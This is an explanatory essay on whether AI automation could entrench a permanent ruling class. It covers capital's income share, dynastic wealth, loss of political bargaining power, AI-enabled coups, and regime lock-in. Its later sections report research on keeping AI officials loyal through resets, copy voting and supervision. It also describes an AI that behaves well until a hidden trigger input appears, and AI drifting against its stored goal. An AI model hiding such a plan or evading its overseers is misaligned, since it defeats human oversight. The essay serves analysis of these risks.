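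Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a wasteful heir interrupts it. The rich save more of their income than other people do, and their investments earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

### Why more machines have raised wages

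As owners buy more tools and machines, each additional one earns less, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. Firms also compete harder for people to operate the machines. Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert where a few families own all the wells. If every family digs more wells, the price of water can fall so far that the families earn less in total than before.

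The strength of this effect depends on how easily firms can replace workers with machines. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% compared with the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 2% more machines per worker, σ is 2. The standard formula for output is

Y = [a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and other equipment), L is labor, and a is a constant. If owners and workers each earn what their capital or labor adds to output, then

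owners' income ÷ workers' income = a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^r

Suppose owners start with a third of all income, or $1 for every $2 that workers earn, and capital per worker then grows tenfold. If σ is 0.5, r is −1, so the ratio of owners' income to workers' income is divided by ten. Owners then get $1 for every $20 that workers earn, or about 5% of the total. If σ is 2, r is 0.5, so the ratio is multiplied by the square root of ten and owners get about 61%. The table also shows what happens to wages if technology stays the same.

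| Elasticity (σ) | Owners' share of income | Wages | Owners' total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 2.0 times as high | 80% lower |
| 1 | 33% | 2.2 times as high | 2.2 times as high |
| 2 | 61% | 1.7 times as high | 5.4 times as high |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 83% | unchanged | 10 times as high |

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor (σ) is above 1, machines and workers are gross substitutes, and accumulating capital raises the owners' share of income. Wages can still rise, so a falling labor share doesn't necessarily make workers poorer.

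Most evidence suggests that σ has been below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labor in the United States. They also point out that inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labor, which suggests that labor was the scarcer input. Piketty's contrary evidence comes from mid-twentieth-century Britain and France, where owners' share of income dipped while capital was unusually scarce. But both governments regulated capital heavily at the time, which could also explain the dip.

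### What full automation would change

If robots could build, repair and operate other robots, a shortage of workers would not limit their use. Owners could keep adding robots without reducing the return on each one as quickly, and owners' share of income would rise toward 100%. No industry has reached that point. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell said that even for computers and electronics, capital earns only about half of the income across the whole supply chain.

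The economist Brian Albrecht finds it plausible that capital's share will rise, but doubts that it will approach 100%. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he argues that people invest in another machine only if it will earn enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for saving rather than spending. Suppose σ is 2, machines at first earn 12% a year before depreciation, they lose 5% of their value each year, and savers want a return of 3%. By the formula above, once capital per worker has quadrupled, earnings fall to 8%, just enough to cover both. Investors then only replace old machines, and owners and workers each get half of all income.

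Rapid progress also makes old machines obsolete sooner. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year, as Albrecht thinks plausible, a machine has to earn 33% a year to give savers their 3%. But robots that could double their number within a year would earn about 100%. Albrecht's intermediate outcome also requires that people remain better or cheaper than machines at some tasks, so it describes an economy without AGI. Such an economy might last for decades, and workers who still earned half of all income could use some of it to buy shares.

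### Whether people would still pay for human work

Customers may prefer a person even when a machine is just as capable. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues in *AI and the Human Condition* that people will keep wanting art, company and entertainment from other people. He also notes that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and only about 1% did two centuries later, while new occupations replaced the old ones. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, described some evidence for a preference for human work in the interview with Patel. In his experiments, people offered much more for a unique art print if a person had made it than if AI had. The price of the human-made print fell a lot when there were 500 copies, while the price of the AI-made one did not change.

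Trammell examined this objection in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay for the research organization Forethought. He showed that even a weak preference for human work could keep labor's share high. In his example, a person's satisfaction is

10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is now the amount of machine-made goods a person consumes and L the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one. If L stays at 1, people spend 12% of their money on human services when K is 2, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. By then they have so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them.

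Trammell still expects labor's share of income to fall toward zero, because inventors keep creating new goods that people can buy instead of human services. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that once people had enough horses, cheese and yurts, they would spend the rest of their money on singers, but their descendants bought cars and smartphones. Human services also take up customers' time, so if machines provide much better entertainment, people might not watch a human performer even for free.

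Imas says that economists don't have the data to settle this, because for most jobs nobody has measured the premium that customers would pay to keep a person involved. Even a substantial labor share could leave most people earning very little if a few star performers received most of the wages.

### What the labor share shows so far

American workers received 53.0% of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The Bureau had reported 53.7% for the first quarter, but it has since revised its data, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Hourly pay still rose by 1.0% over the year after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.1%.

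This is consistent with machines becoming better substitutes for workers, but it is weak evidence that AI is the cause. Imas said in June that researchers could find hardly any effect of AI on economy-wide employment. He also cited a study that finds no long-run fall in labor's share when accounting methods are kept consistent. The next few years will be more informative, since a decline caused by AI should be largest in the industries that automate the most.

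### How owners could become dynasties

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. In 2023, the wealthiest 1% of American households owned 54% of the shares that households held, and the poorer half owned 1%.

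If wages disappeared and everyone's wealth were in the same index fund, income would be as unequal as wealth is now, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. The real figure would probably be above 0.75, because about half of the poorer half's wealth is in housing, and an ordinary house in Kansas City would not become much more useful in an automated economy. A quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

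Differences in saving would then compound over time. Suppose two equally rich families each earn 10% a year on their investments, but one spends 1% of its wealth each year and the other spends 5%. Their fortunes grow by 9% and 5% a year, so after t years the more frugal family is (1.09/1.05)^t times as rich as the other. This ratio doubles about every 18.5 years and reaches about 42 after a century. By then the family that spends more would be about 130 times as rich as when it started, so it would be poor only relative to the other family.

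Large investors may also earn higher returns because they can buy into fast-growing private companies that most people have no access to. According to Trammell and Patel, private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They attribute this mainly to the growing importance of technology and other assets whose value outsiders find hard to judge. Unlike most small investors, large investors can afford to study a company's technology before they buy.

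Today, founders and early employees can become rich without inheriting anything. Anthropic's co-founders, for example, became billionaires through their work. Trammell and Patel expect this source of new fortunes to disappear when AI can found and run companies, because investors would no longer have to share the gains with talented people. Luck would still create some new fortunes, but a person without capital would have nothing to invest and no wages to save.

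Many family fortunes have ended because an heir spent the money. After full automation, an heir who spent everything could not earn it back, and neither could his children. Families would therefore have more reason to use trusts that pay heirs an income but don't let them spend the capital. An AI trustee might follow the founder's instructions for centuries. Charitable foundations could also grow very large. American law generally requires them to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but this would hardly slow their growth if their investments earned 50% a year.

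Patel suggested in the interview that the Rockefellers do not own everything partly because families once had no easy way to invest in the whole economy. A few companies produced most of the growth, and a family that missed them fell behind. Index funds have since made investing in the whole economy much easier. Imas argued that people do not usually accumulate wealth for its own sake. Past industrialists built libraries and bought things, and people who seek wealth often want to be admired. Trammell, however, thinks that if most rich people spend their money and a handful never do, the handful will eventually own most of the wealth.

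Even investors who save everything can lose what they have. Trammell and Patel show that the long-run winners would follow something like the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to risk. For a bet that doubles the stake 60% of the time and loses it otherwise, the rule is to bet 20% of one's wealth each time. An investor who bets everything each time will soon be ruined, and one who never bets will fall behind those who follow the rule.

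Inequality between countries could grow in much the same way. Poor countries have been able to catch up because foreign machinery and know-how made their workers far more productive. If machines could run without workers, a country with little capital would have little to offer investors. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so poor countries could not close the gap even if they owned all of them.

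### Whether AI's owners would be the ones to benefit

In Trammell and Patel's model, the families that end up richest are those that start rich, save the most, invest well and restrict what their heirs can do with the money. They don't need to control data or AI. A family that made its fortune from supermarkets and put it all into index funds could end up far richer than an AI founder who gave his money away. The model therefore gives more support to the prediction that a hereditary class of owners will form than to the prediction that the owners of AI companies will be at the top of it.

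Competition could also prevent AI companies from keeping most of the money their technology makes. If several companies offer equally good models, they have to lower their prices, and customers get most of the benefit. Trammell and Patel note that railroads enriched their owners less than they enriched the people who shipped goods on them. Imas contrasts electricity, whose benefits went mainly to its users, with social media, where the platforms kept much of the profit. He thinks AI will be more like electricity if open-weight models stay only six to nine months behind the best closed ones.

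So far, much of the money that AI companies receive goes to their suppliers. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Nvidia, which supplies AI chips, keeps about three quarters of its revenue after production costs.

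Competition between AI companies would help people without income less, because lower prices are worth most to those who can afford to buy a lot. The factories, land and robots that use AI would also still have owners.

### Who can buy a share of AI

When Trammell and Patel published their essay, ordinary investors could not buy shares in the leading AI start-ups directly. By June 2026, Trammell expected access to widen and estimated that private companies made up well under 20% of the value of American companies, excluding tiny ones. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, went public that month, raising $75 billion at first and a total of $85.7 billion after selling additional shares. Anthropic went public in November and raised $81.3 billion. OpenAI is still private and now expects to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of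 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for individual investors, as Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. At the offer price, the full 20% would be worth about $16 billion, or roughly 1.5% of the company. Many more people may own a little of Anthropic through index funds in their retirement accounts, as Revell explains in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*. But a retirement account pays little to someone who has saved little, and 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022, even indirectly.

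Buying shares also doesn't give the public control. Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes through a single special share. Other shareholders can receive part of the profits but, as at Meta, cannot outvote the people in charge. If more companies adopt such arrangements, a few people could keep control of AI even if many share the wealth it creates.

The fall in AI stocks in the autumn of 2026 showed how quickly AI fortunes can shrink. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Chip stocks lost about a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. OpenAI lowered the valuation it was seeking from at least $1.4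 trillion to $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had hoped.

Such a fall can ruin investors who borrowed money or put everything into one company, but it does not give their shares to people who had none. If all shares lost a quarter of their value, the richest 1% would still own 54% of them. Trammell and Patel's argument is also about the income from capital, not its price on the stock market. Share prices can fall while dividends rise, for instance because interest rates have gone up. The fall in 2026 is therefore better evidence that today's AI billionaires are not secure than that owners in general will not gain.

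### Whether the owners could keep what they own

Trammell and Patel think that little except a progressive tax on capital could keep inequality from becoming extreme. Albrecht objects that workers would pay for such a tax. Suppose savers insist on earning 4% after tax. If the government takes a fifth of the return, investments have to earn 5% before tax. Firms then buy fewer machines, and workers with less equipment produce and earn less. Even a worldwide tax would not prevent this, because people could still spend their money instead of investing it.

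This objection is strongest while most people still live on wages. Once wages are close to zero, a tax can hardly lower them further, and the government can give the revenue to people who have no other income. But Albrecht's argument shows that introducing a tax long before full automation could do harm.

Thompson doubts that property law would survive such a large change. He finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything but remains under human control and subject to the property rules of 2025. He expects people's idea of property to change if machines provide abundance for everyone. Earlier aristocracies lost their land when governments stopped recognizing their claims, so a legal title protects its owner only while a government enforces it.

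Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that the conclusion follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but considers several of those assumptions implausible. Trammell and Patel assume, for example, that people will remain the main owners of capital, that people will be able to make sensible decisions about it when AI is far more intelligent than they are, and that governments will respect private property even if one person owns a galaxy. If AI systems could own property, Mowshowitz expects them to invest better than people and end up with nearly all of it. He also thinks aging might be cured, in which case the same people could stay rich forever without leaving anything to heirs.

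Thompson and Mowshowitz also question whether extreme inequality would matter if everyone were well off. Thompson asks why people should mind not owning the robots if the robots meet all their material needs. Mowshowitz would gladly accept a world where he lived comfortably and someone else owned the Andromeda galaxy, as long as the political system was stable. But he agrees that people are often right to fear great wealth, because its owners can use it to gain political power.

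## Whether people who are not needed for work lose political power

In a democracy, people who own nothing can still vote to tax those who own the machines. According to the premise about political power (4), they would lose this ability in practice, if not in law, once governments and armies no longer needed their work. How plausible this is depends partly on why ordinary people gained political power.

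### Why elites shared power

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson argued that Western elites gave poorer people the vote in the nineteenth century because they feared a revolution. Britain, for example, extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884.

Suppose an elite has wealth of 100 and faces a 20% chance of losing everything in a revolution. If it concedes nothing, it will keep 80 on average. If it can prevent the revolution by giving away 15, it will keep 85, so it gains by conceding. Now suppose loyal machines cut the risk to 1%. Conceding nothing then leaves the elite with 99 on average, and it would be foolish to give away more than 1. An elite that cares only about its wealth will make a concession that removes the threat if

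cost of the concession < chance of revolution × wealth at stake

The elite could also keep its power by paying the poor. But revolt is a serious danger only at certain times, such as during a recession, and the elite can stop paying afterward. Suppose revolt is possible one year in ten, and a poor family receives $1,000 in each of those years. The family averages $100 a year, while a vote that secured the payment every year would bring in $1,000. If revolt were possible nine years in ten, the family would average $900 a year without the vote and might settle for that. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) mentions that they later corrected the proposition behind this result, so the exact conditions may differ.

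In this model, the elite pays nothing when a revolution has no chance. If machines made revolution permanently hopeless, people without the vote would get neither money nor power.

The model assumes that an elite cannot take the vote back, so it does not apply directly to existing democracies. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) presents a later model in which democracies redistribute wealth, which gives the rich a motive for a coup. Very unequal countries may then swing back and forth between democracy and dictatorship. Suppose an elite has 100 and taxes take 15. If it would keep everything after a successful coup and lose everything after a failed one, a coup is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above 85%. If taxes take 60, a chance above 40% is enough.

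Trammell and Patel expect redistribution to become easier after full automation, as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to reward hard work, and voters tend to find inherited income less fair than wages. But higher taxes would also give the owners more to gain from ending democracy.

An elite may be able to hold political power without a coup. In a 2008 model, Acemoglu and Robinson distinguished legal power, such as the right to vote, from the informal power that comes from money, organization and violence. An elite that loses its legal privileges can invest more in informal power, for example by bribing politicians or hiring gunmen. A small group has more reason to do this than a large one, because each member gets a larger share of the gains. After the American Civil War, formerly enslaved men gained the vote, but the white Southern elite regained control through violence,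 poll taxes and literacy tests. AI could make informal power cheaper, because the owners of AI could buy lobbying, persuasion and protection without recruiting many people.

The British record broadly fits the theory. The Gini coefficient for incomes in England and Wales rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then fell to 0.443 by 1901. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. These figures show that redistribution followed the extension of the vote, but not that fear of revolution led the elite to extend it. Acemoglu and Robinson discuss three other explanations: the elite's values changed, rival factions within the elite wanted new supporters, or the middle class pushed for reform. They think all three probably contributed, especially to women's suffrage, but that fear of revolution was the main reason the poor got the vote.

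Evidence from other countries is mixed. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* reports that Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms after the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany, but it also points to many large demonstrations that produced no obvious reform. Haggard and Kaufman's *Inequality and Regime Change* (2012) examined countries that became democracies between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict between rich and poor over income or wealth in just over half of the cases. Many countries therefore became democratic for other reasons, some of which might still matter after automation.

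### How automation could end the bargain

Ben Garfinkel applied the theory to AI in 2021. As Trammell and Patel summarize the argument, industrialization gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organize, and these workers will lose their political power when AI removes their economic power. Strikes would no longer stop production, and governments could fight wars without conscripts. Industrial employers also benefited from public schools because they needed educated workers, which the owners of machines would not need. On this view, democracy may be a product of the period between industrialization and full automation. It has been common for only about two of the fifty centuries since the first states appeared.

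*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could give governments and companies less reason to invest in people. A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' work benefits when they are healthy and well educated. If AI produced nearly all the wealth, the state would earn more by building data centers than by building schools. The title refers to the "resource curse", the tendency of some states that live on oil or diamonds to neglect or exploit their people. The same neglect could happen without anyone planning a dictatorship, since a finance minister might cut school spending only to balance the budget.

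Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning from the economy to culture and the state in *Position*, a paper on what they call "gradual disempowerment". People influence all three openly, as voters and customers, but also because institutions depend on their work. For instance, a clerk can object to a cruel order, and officials have to listen to the public when they need information from it. As AI replaces people, this influence weakens, and companies that profit from AI can use the money to shape laws and public opinion in ways that increase their profits.

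Gradual disempowerment could also affect the owners. If an investor had to leave every decision to AI because competitors did the same, they would be rich but no longer in charge. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore gives more support to the claim that most people would lose power than to the claim that an elite would gain it.

*AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson and others, warns about people who seize power deliberately. Someone who wants to overthrow a government today needs the help of many soldiers and officials, but a leader with enough AI could do without them. According to 80,000 Hours, such a person might control military AI through the official chain of command, through secret loyalties or by hacking. Automating a small part of the army could be enough, since a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

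Rose Hadshar, who works with Davidson at Forethought, thinks military coups are only part of the danger. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, she said she was most worried about power grabs, great wealth and public confusion acting together. She doubts a country like the United States would abolish the vote, but she imagines party insiders relying on biased AI systems to choose candidates who suit the technology companies. In this scenario, nobody has a job, so the candidates compete to offer the largest public payments. Voters accept this because they are getting richer, while a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment.

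These accounts predict different warning signs. A coup might come suddenly, even in a country whose schools and hospitals were better than ever. The intelligence curse would show up earlier, as falling public spending on people. Gradual disempowerment would also show up earlier, as officials lost the ability to explain or overrule the AI systems they used. In Hadshar's scenario, both spending and turnout could stay high, so observers would have to check whether elections still changed important policies.

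Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of a gradual loss of power treat people as onlookers. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička thinks the professionals whose jobs are now at risk may organize better than earlier workers did. He also expects countries to differ, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers and China's Communist Party has tighter control of companies. But he concedes that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect. His objection gives reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but it doesn't show that protesters would win, especially if they waited until machines did the policing.

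### Evidence from oil states, armies and surveillance

No country has automated all work, but some governments already get most of their money from an industry that employs few of their citizens. According to Hadshar, oil provides roughly 90% of government revenue in Equatorial Guinea, 70% in the Gulf states and 30% in Norway. The first two have little or no democracy, while Norway is one of the world's most democratic countries.

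Norway may have avoided the resource curse because it was a democracy long before it began producing oil in the 1970s. If so, other established democracies might survive AI too. But Norway's government also still depends on ordinary taxpayers, and that may be the reason instead. Hadshar worries that AI could eventually supply nearly all government revenue, which would make even an old democracy more like Equatorial Guinea in this respect. Norway's experience fits both explanations, so we can't use it to choose between them.

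Researchers also disagree about whether oil causes autocracy at all. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that such countries might have been undemocratic anyway. They followed individual countries over many decades and found that they did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that oil began to harm democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and kept more of the profits. If they are right, it matters a great deal whether AI profits go to governments or stay with private owners.

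Even if oil does harm democracy, it is an imperfect guide to AI. An oil state still needs people to guard the wells, police the capital and run the ministries. Automation could remove that need too, which would make the oil comparison too optimistic. On the other hand, most of today's leading AI companies are in the United States, which has old democratic institutions, while many oil states had weak ones when they began earning oil money.

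Military history gives some support to the idea that governments share power with people they need. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, many of whom had fought in the First World War while unable to vote, and to many women over 30. The United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, after years of protest that men too young to vote could be drafted to fight in Vietnam. However, Britain had no conscription when it extended the vote in the nineteenth century, and the Soviet Union had millions of conscripts but no free elections. Mass armies may have made democracy more likely, but they were neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

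More direct evidence about AI and protest comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether local unrest led officials to buy facial-recognition systems, and whether these systems then reduced unrest. It compares 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, identified from a database of news reports, with nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. Local governments bought more facial-recognition AI and high-resolution cameras after unrest in their area.

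Whether the purchases worked is harder to measure, because officials buy the most equipment where they expect the most trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but not how many cameras a city already owns. Weather that usually led to more unrest had less effect in places that had already invested heavily in the technology. The companies that won the contracts also innovated more afterward, so repression helped the AI industry, which could then supply better tools for repression.

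This is good evidence that AI can make protest less of a threat, and in the bargaining theory a smaller threat means smaller concessions. But the study measured local unrest, not attempts at revolution. Human police officers still had to act on what the cameras recorded, and they could have refused.

### Which replies survive machine police and armies

People can put pressure on a government by refusing to work or by refusing to use force for it. Automation could remove both kinds of pressure, in either order.

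| | People serve as police and soldiers | Machines do the policing and fighting |
|---|---|---|
| **The economy needs most people's work** | Strikes and mutinies both hurt the government | Strikes still hurt, but nobody can mutiny |
| **The economy hardly needs anyone's work** | Soldiers can still refuse orders | Neither strikes nor mutinies are possible |

Soldiers can decide who governs by refusing orders. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament, but the troops refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. A population without jobs would still have some protection if its army consisted of people who might do the same. That protection depends largely on how quickly armies automate. Military procurement is usually slow, but Hadshar fears that armies will have little practice in checking AI when a war or an arms race suddenly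 makes them hurry.

Trammell and Patel argue that people could keep power even if nobody needed their work, because power can also come from the ability to destroy. Their example is a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. Such threats are illegal today, but they think a future society could find a way to give everyone enough power to demand a say in its laws, without giving anyone enough to wreck it. In the earlier numerical example, if this raised the elite's risk of losing everything from 1% back to 20%, the elite would again be better off conceding 15.

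This might work in theory, but it is hard to see how a society would arrange it. A virus would kill other poor people as well as the rich, so a threat to release one would be most believable from someone who didn't care who died. That would give power to the most reckless people instead of the majority. An elite with machine police would also have strong reasons to watch for such threats and prevent them. A rival state with its own weapons could still threaten the elite with destruction after automation, but it might not care about the elite's subjects.

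Another reply is that most powerful people would themselves lose if a tiny group took control. 80,000 Hours counts this among the main reasons for hope. If a president and one AI company could rule alone, they would no longer need senators, judges, generals or other billionaires, so those people have good reason to stop them. They have far more influence than ordinary voters, and they could use it while the police and army still consisted of people. Once machines had replaced the police and soldiers, generals would have no troops to command, and judges could do little if the machines ignored their rulings. This protection would then survive only if several groups controlled their own forces, and those groups might share power among themselves and exclude everyone else.

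The most familiar reply is that the right to vote does not depend on having a job. Pensioners, students and unemployed people vote today, and in many countries pensioners are among the voters politicians most want to please. Roughly four in ten American adults do not have a job. Societies evidently grant political rights for reasons other than economic value, and these rights would not end automatically when wages fell. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, adds that growth and capable governments may soften AI's harm to advanced democracies.

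Hadshar agrees that beliefs about equality matter but doesn't think they are a reliable safeguard. Only a minority of the world's people live in democracies, and AI could change what people believe, perhaps even persuading many that AI systems deserve the vote more than humans do. She also points out that a public payment is less secure than the ability to work, because a government can stop the payment but can't take away the ability, though it can imprison the person. Today's pensioners live in countries where other people, many of them the pensioners' own children, still work, pay taxes and serve in the army. The pensioners' security is therefore weaker evidence about a country in which nobody is needed.

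Still, the right to vote could survive full automation if the machines obeyed the law. Suppose a robot police force followed court rulings and accepted the certified winner of an election as its commander. A majority with no jobs and no weapons could then elect a government to tax the owners, and the owners could not bribe or frighten the robots into ignoring the result. Such a force might protect democracy better than human soldiers, who have often joined coups. If the robots obeyed a particular president or company instead, elections would continue only as long as that president or company allowed them.

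## Whether AI could keep a regime from decaying

Machine police could protect an elite from strikes and mutinies, but past regimes also fell to invaders, new ideas and successors who wanted something else. An elite would be impossible to remove (5) only if those dangers disappeared too. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the most detailed argument that this could happen. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years.

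They argue that this is feasible but say little about how likely it is. AI about as capable as people would be enough, without superintelligence. The institution, whether a dictatorship or a democracy, would have to store its goals without error, employ AI that keeps pursuing them, and stop anyone who tried to overthrow it.

### Storing a goal

A founder who wants to be obeyed after death has to leave instructions, and written instructions never cover everything. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a technology invented after they died. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a mind instead, either a detailed digital copy of a human brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI system that has discussed many hard cases with the founders. Officials could start it up centuries later and ask it about a new dilemma.

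Stored data decays, but an institution can repair it by keeping several copies and going with the majority. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of going wrong before the next check, and the copies fail independently. With three copies, the majority is wrong with a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,400. With five copies it is about 1 in 100,000, and with eleven about 1 in 2.3 billion. Copies in the same building don't fail independently, because one fire can destroy them all, so the institution would spread them around the world. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then wipe them out. Asteroids and volcanoes threaten humanity mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, and AI could run on nuclear power until the dust settled.

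### Keeping AI officials loyal

The institution also needs officials who act on the stored goal. Getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend is called **alignment**, and nobody yet knows how to do it reliably. Finnveden and colleagues expect alignment to be easier for a dominant institution. AI no smarter than people could be enough for its purposes, and it could use slow and expensive methods because it would have no competitors. It could also accept AI whose values were only close to the founders', since the alternative would be to trust a long line of human heirs.

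An AI official might still change as it learned. Error correction repairs damaged data, but it can't stop an AI from drawing new conclusions from correct data. For example, an AI told to protect a ruling family's interests might conclude after two centuries that the family would be happier without power.

To prevent this, the institution could frequently reset its officials to an earlier state. For an important decision, it could start several copies of the original AI, explain the situation to each in a different way, and let them discuss it and vote. Less experienced copies could supervise those that had learned more, and testers could put officials through simulated crises or inspect their internal computations. If a particular argument kept turning officials against the goal, the institution could forbid them to consider it. In the extreme case, it could stop all progress in philosophy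 and technology.

Voting helps only if the copies go wrong for different reasons. Suppose a regime has a million AI guards, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of turning against it each day. If they failed independently, one guard would turn about every three years, and the others could deal with it. But if all the guards were copies of one model and one message could turn them all, the regime might not survive the first failure.

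Tests also miss situations that the testers cannot create. An AI might behave perfectly until somebody showed it the factors of a number too large for the testers to factor. Finnveden and colleagues would put an AI under close supervision whenever such an input appeared, or look for a hidden plan in its internal computations. They are less confident about preventing drift than about the rest of their argument. They know of no convincing reason why prevention would fail, but they can't rule out every cause.

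### Stopping challengers

The last part of the argument assumes that the institution already has "uncontested military and economic dominance". It could then make loyal AI systems that far outnumber people, and assign one to watch each person if necessary.

Using AI to watch everyone would be expensive at today's prices. In 2022, according to Finnveden and colleagues, hardware with about the computing power of a human brain cost roughly $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, around six times what the world economy produces. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. If that continued, the annual cost would fall to between $2.3 trillion and $117 trillion after a decade, and an automated economy would be much larger. Finnveden and colleagues also doubt that a dominant institution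 would need to watch everyone. It would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space. Their main uncertainty here is hacking, because an attack on a highly centralized system could do damage everywhere at once.

The table shows how AGI could affect what they list as past causes of instability.

| Past cause | What AGI could change | What this requires |
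|---|---|---|
| Foreign powers | Under a world government, there would be no outsiders to invade or set a different example | Dominance over the whole world |
| Aging and death | Medicine could stop aging, and AI officials would not age at all | Medical progress or loyal AI |
| New technology and values | A dominant power could stay ahead of any group that an invention favored, and the major inventions might eventually run out | Dominance, or an end to major inventions |
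| Internal rebellion | AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might join a revolt or let it succeed | Loyal AI and far more force than the population has |

Loyal AI would therefore do little by itself to protect a regime from foreign powers, which can change a country without invading it. Japan had almost entirely given up guns during its long isolation, but it rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853.

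### Why early choices might last

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill builds on this argument and says more about why people would use the technology. He imagines a government that trains an AGI to enforce its constitution and keeps the original version to check later ones, as if the US Supreme Court could ask James Madison what he had meant. Rulers might also live indefinitely. If Stalin could have copied his mind in the 1950s, his copies could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. A regime might not even need surveillance if it could design its citizens, most of whom might be AI, to support it.

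A ruler wouldn't need all of this at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who can secure their power for only ten years but use that time to secure another twenty, then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If that risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the regime's chance of lasting indefinitely is about 81%. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the regime has only a 35% chance of getting through ten periods, although those ten would cover about 10,000 years.

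MacAskill expects rulers to try to stop their regimes from decaying, because people who hold power have usually tried to keep it. Rapid progress in AI would give them further reasons. New weapons and persuasive new ideologies could threaten everyone, so surveillance would seem prudent, and rulers who expected to live for centuries would have more to lose. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the paper, he puts the chance that AI starts to improve explosively within ten years at more than one in three. He isn't confident that the lasting effects he describes will follow, but he thinks they are likely enough to prepare for.

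His claim is broader than one about a permanent elite. He cares more about which values last than about which people or regimes do. He suggests, for instance, that the American founders might shape the distant future if AI came to enforce a constitution based on theirs. Their values would then last without their descendants ruling.

### How far AI's owners are from dominance

The owners of AI companies have no armies, and their governments can tax, regulate or expropriate them. Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $68 billion, less than 0.1% of world economic output. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones.

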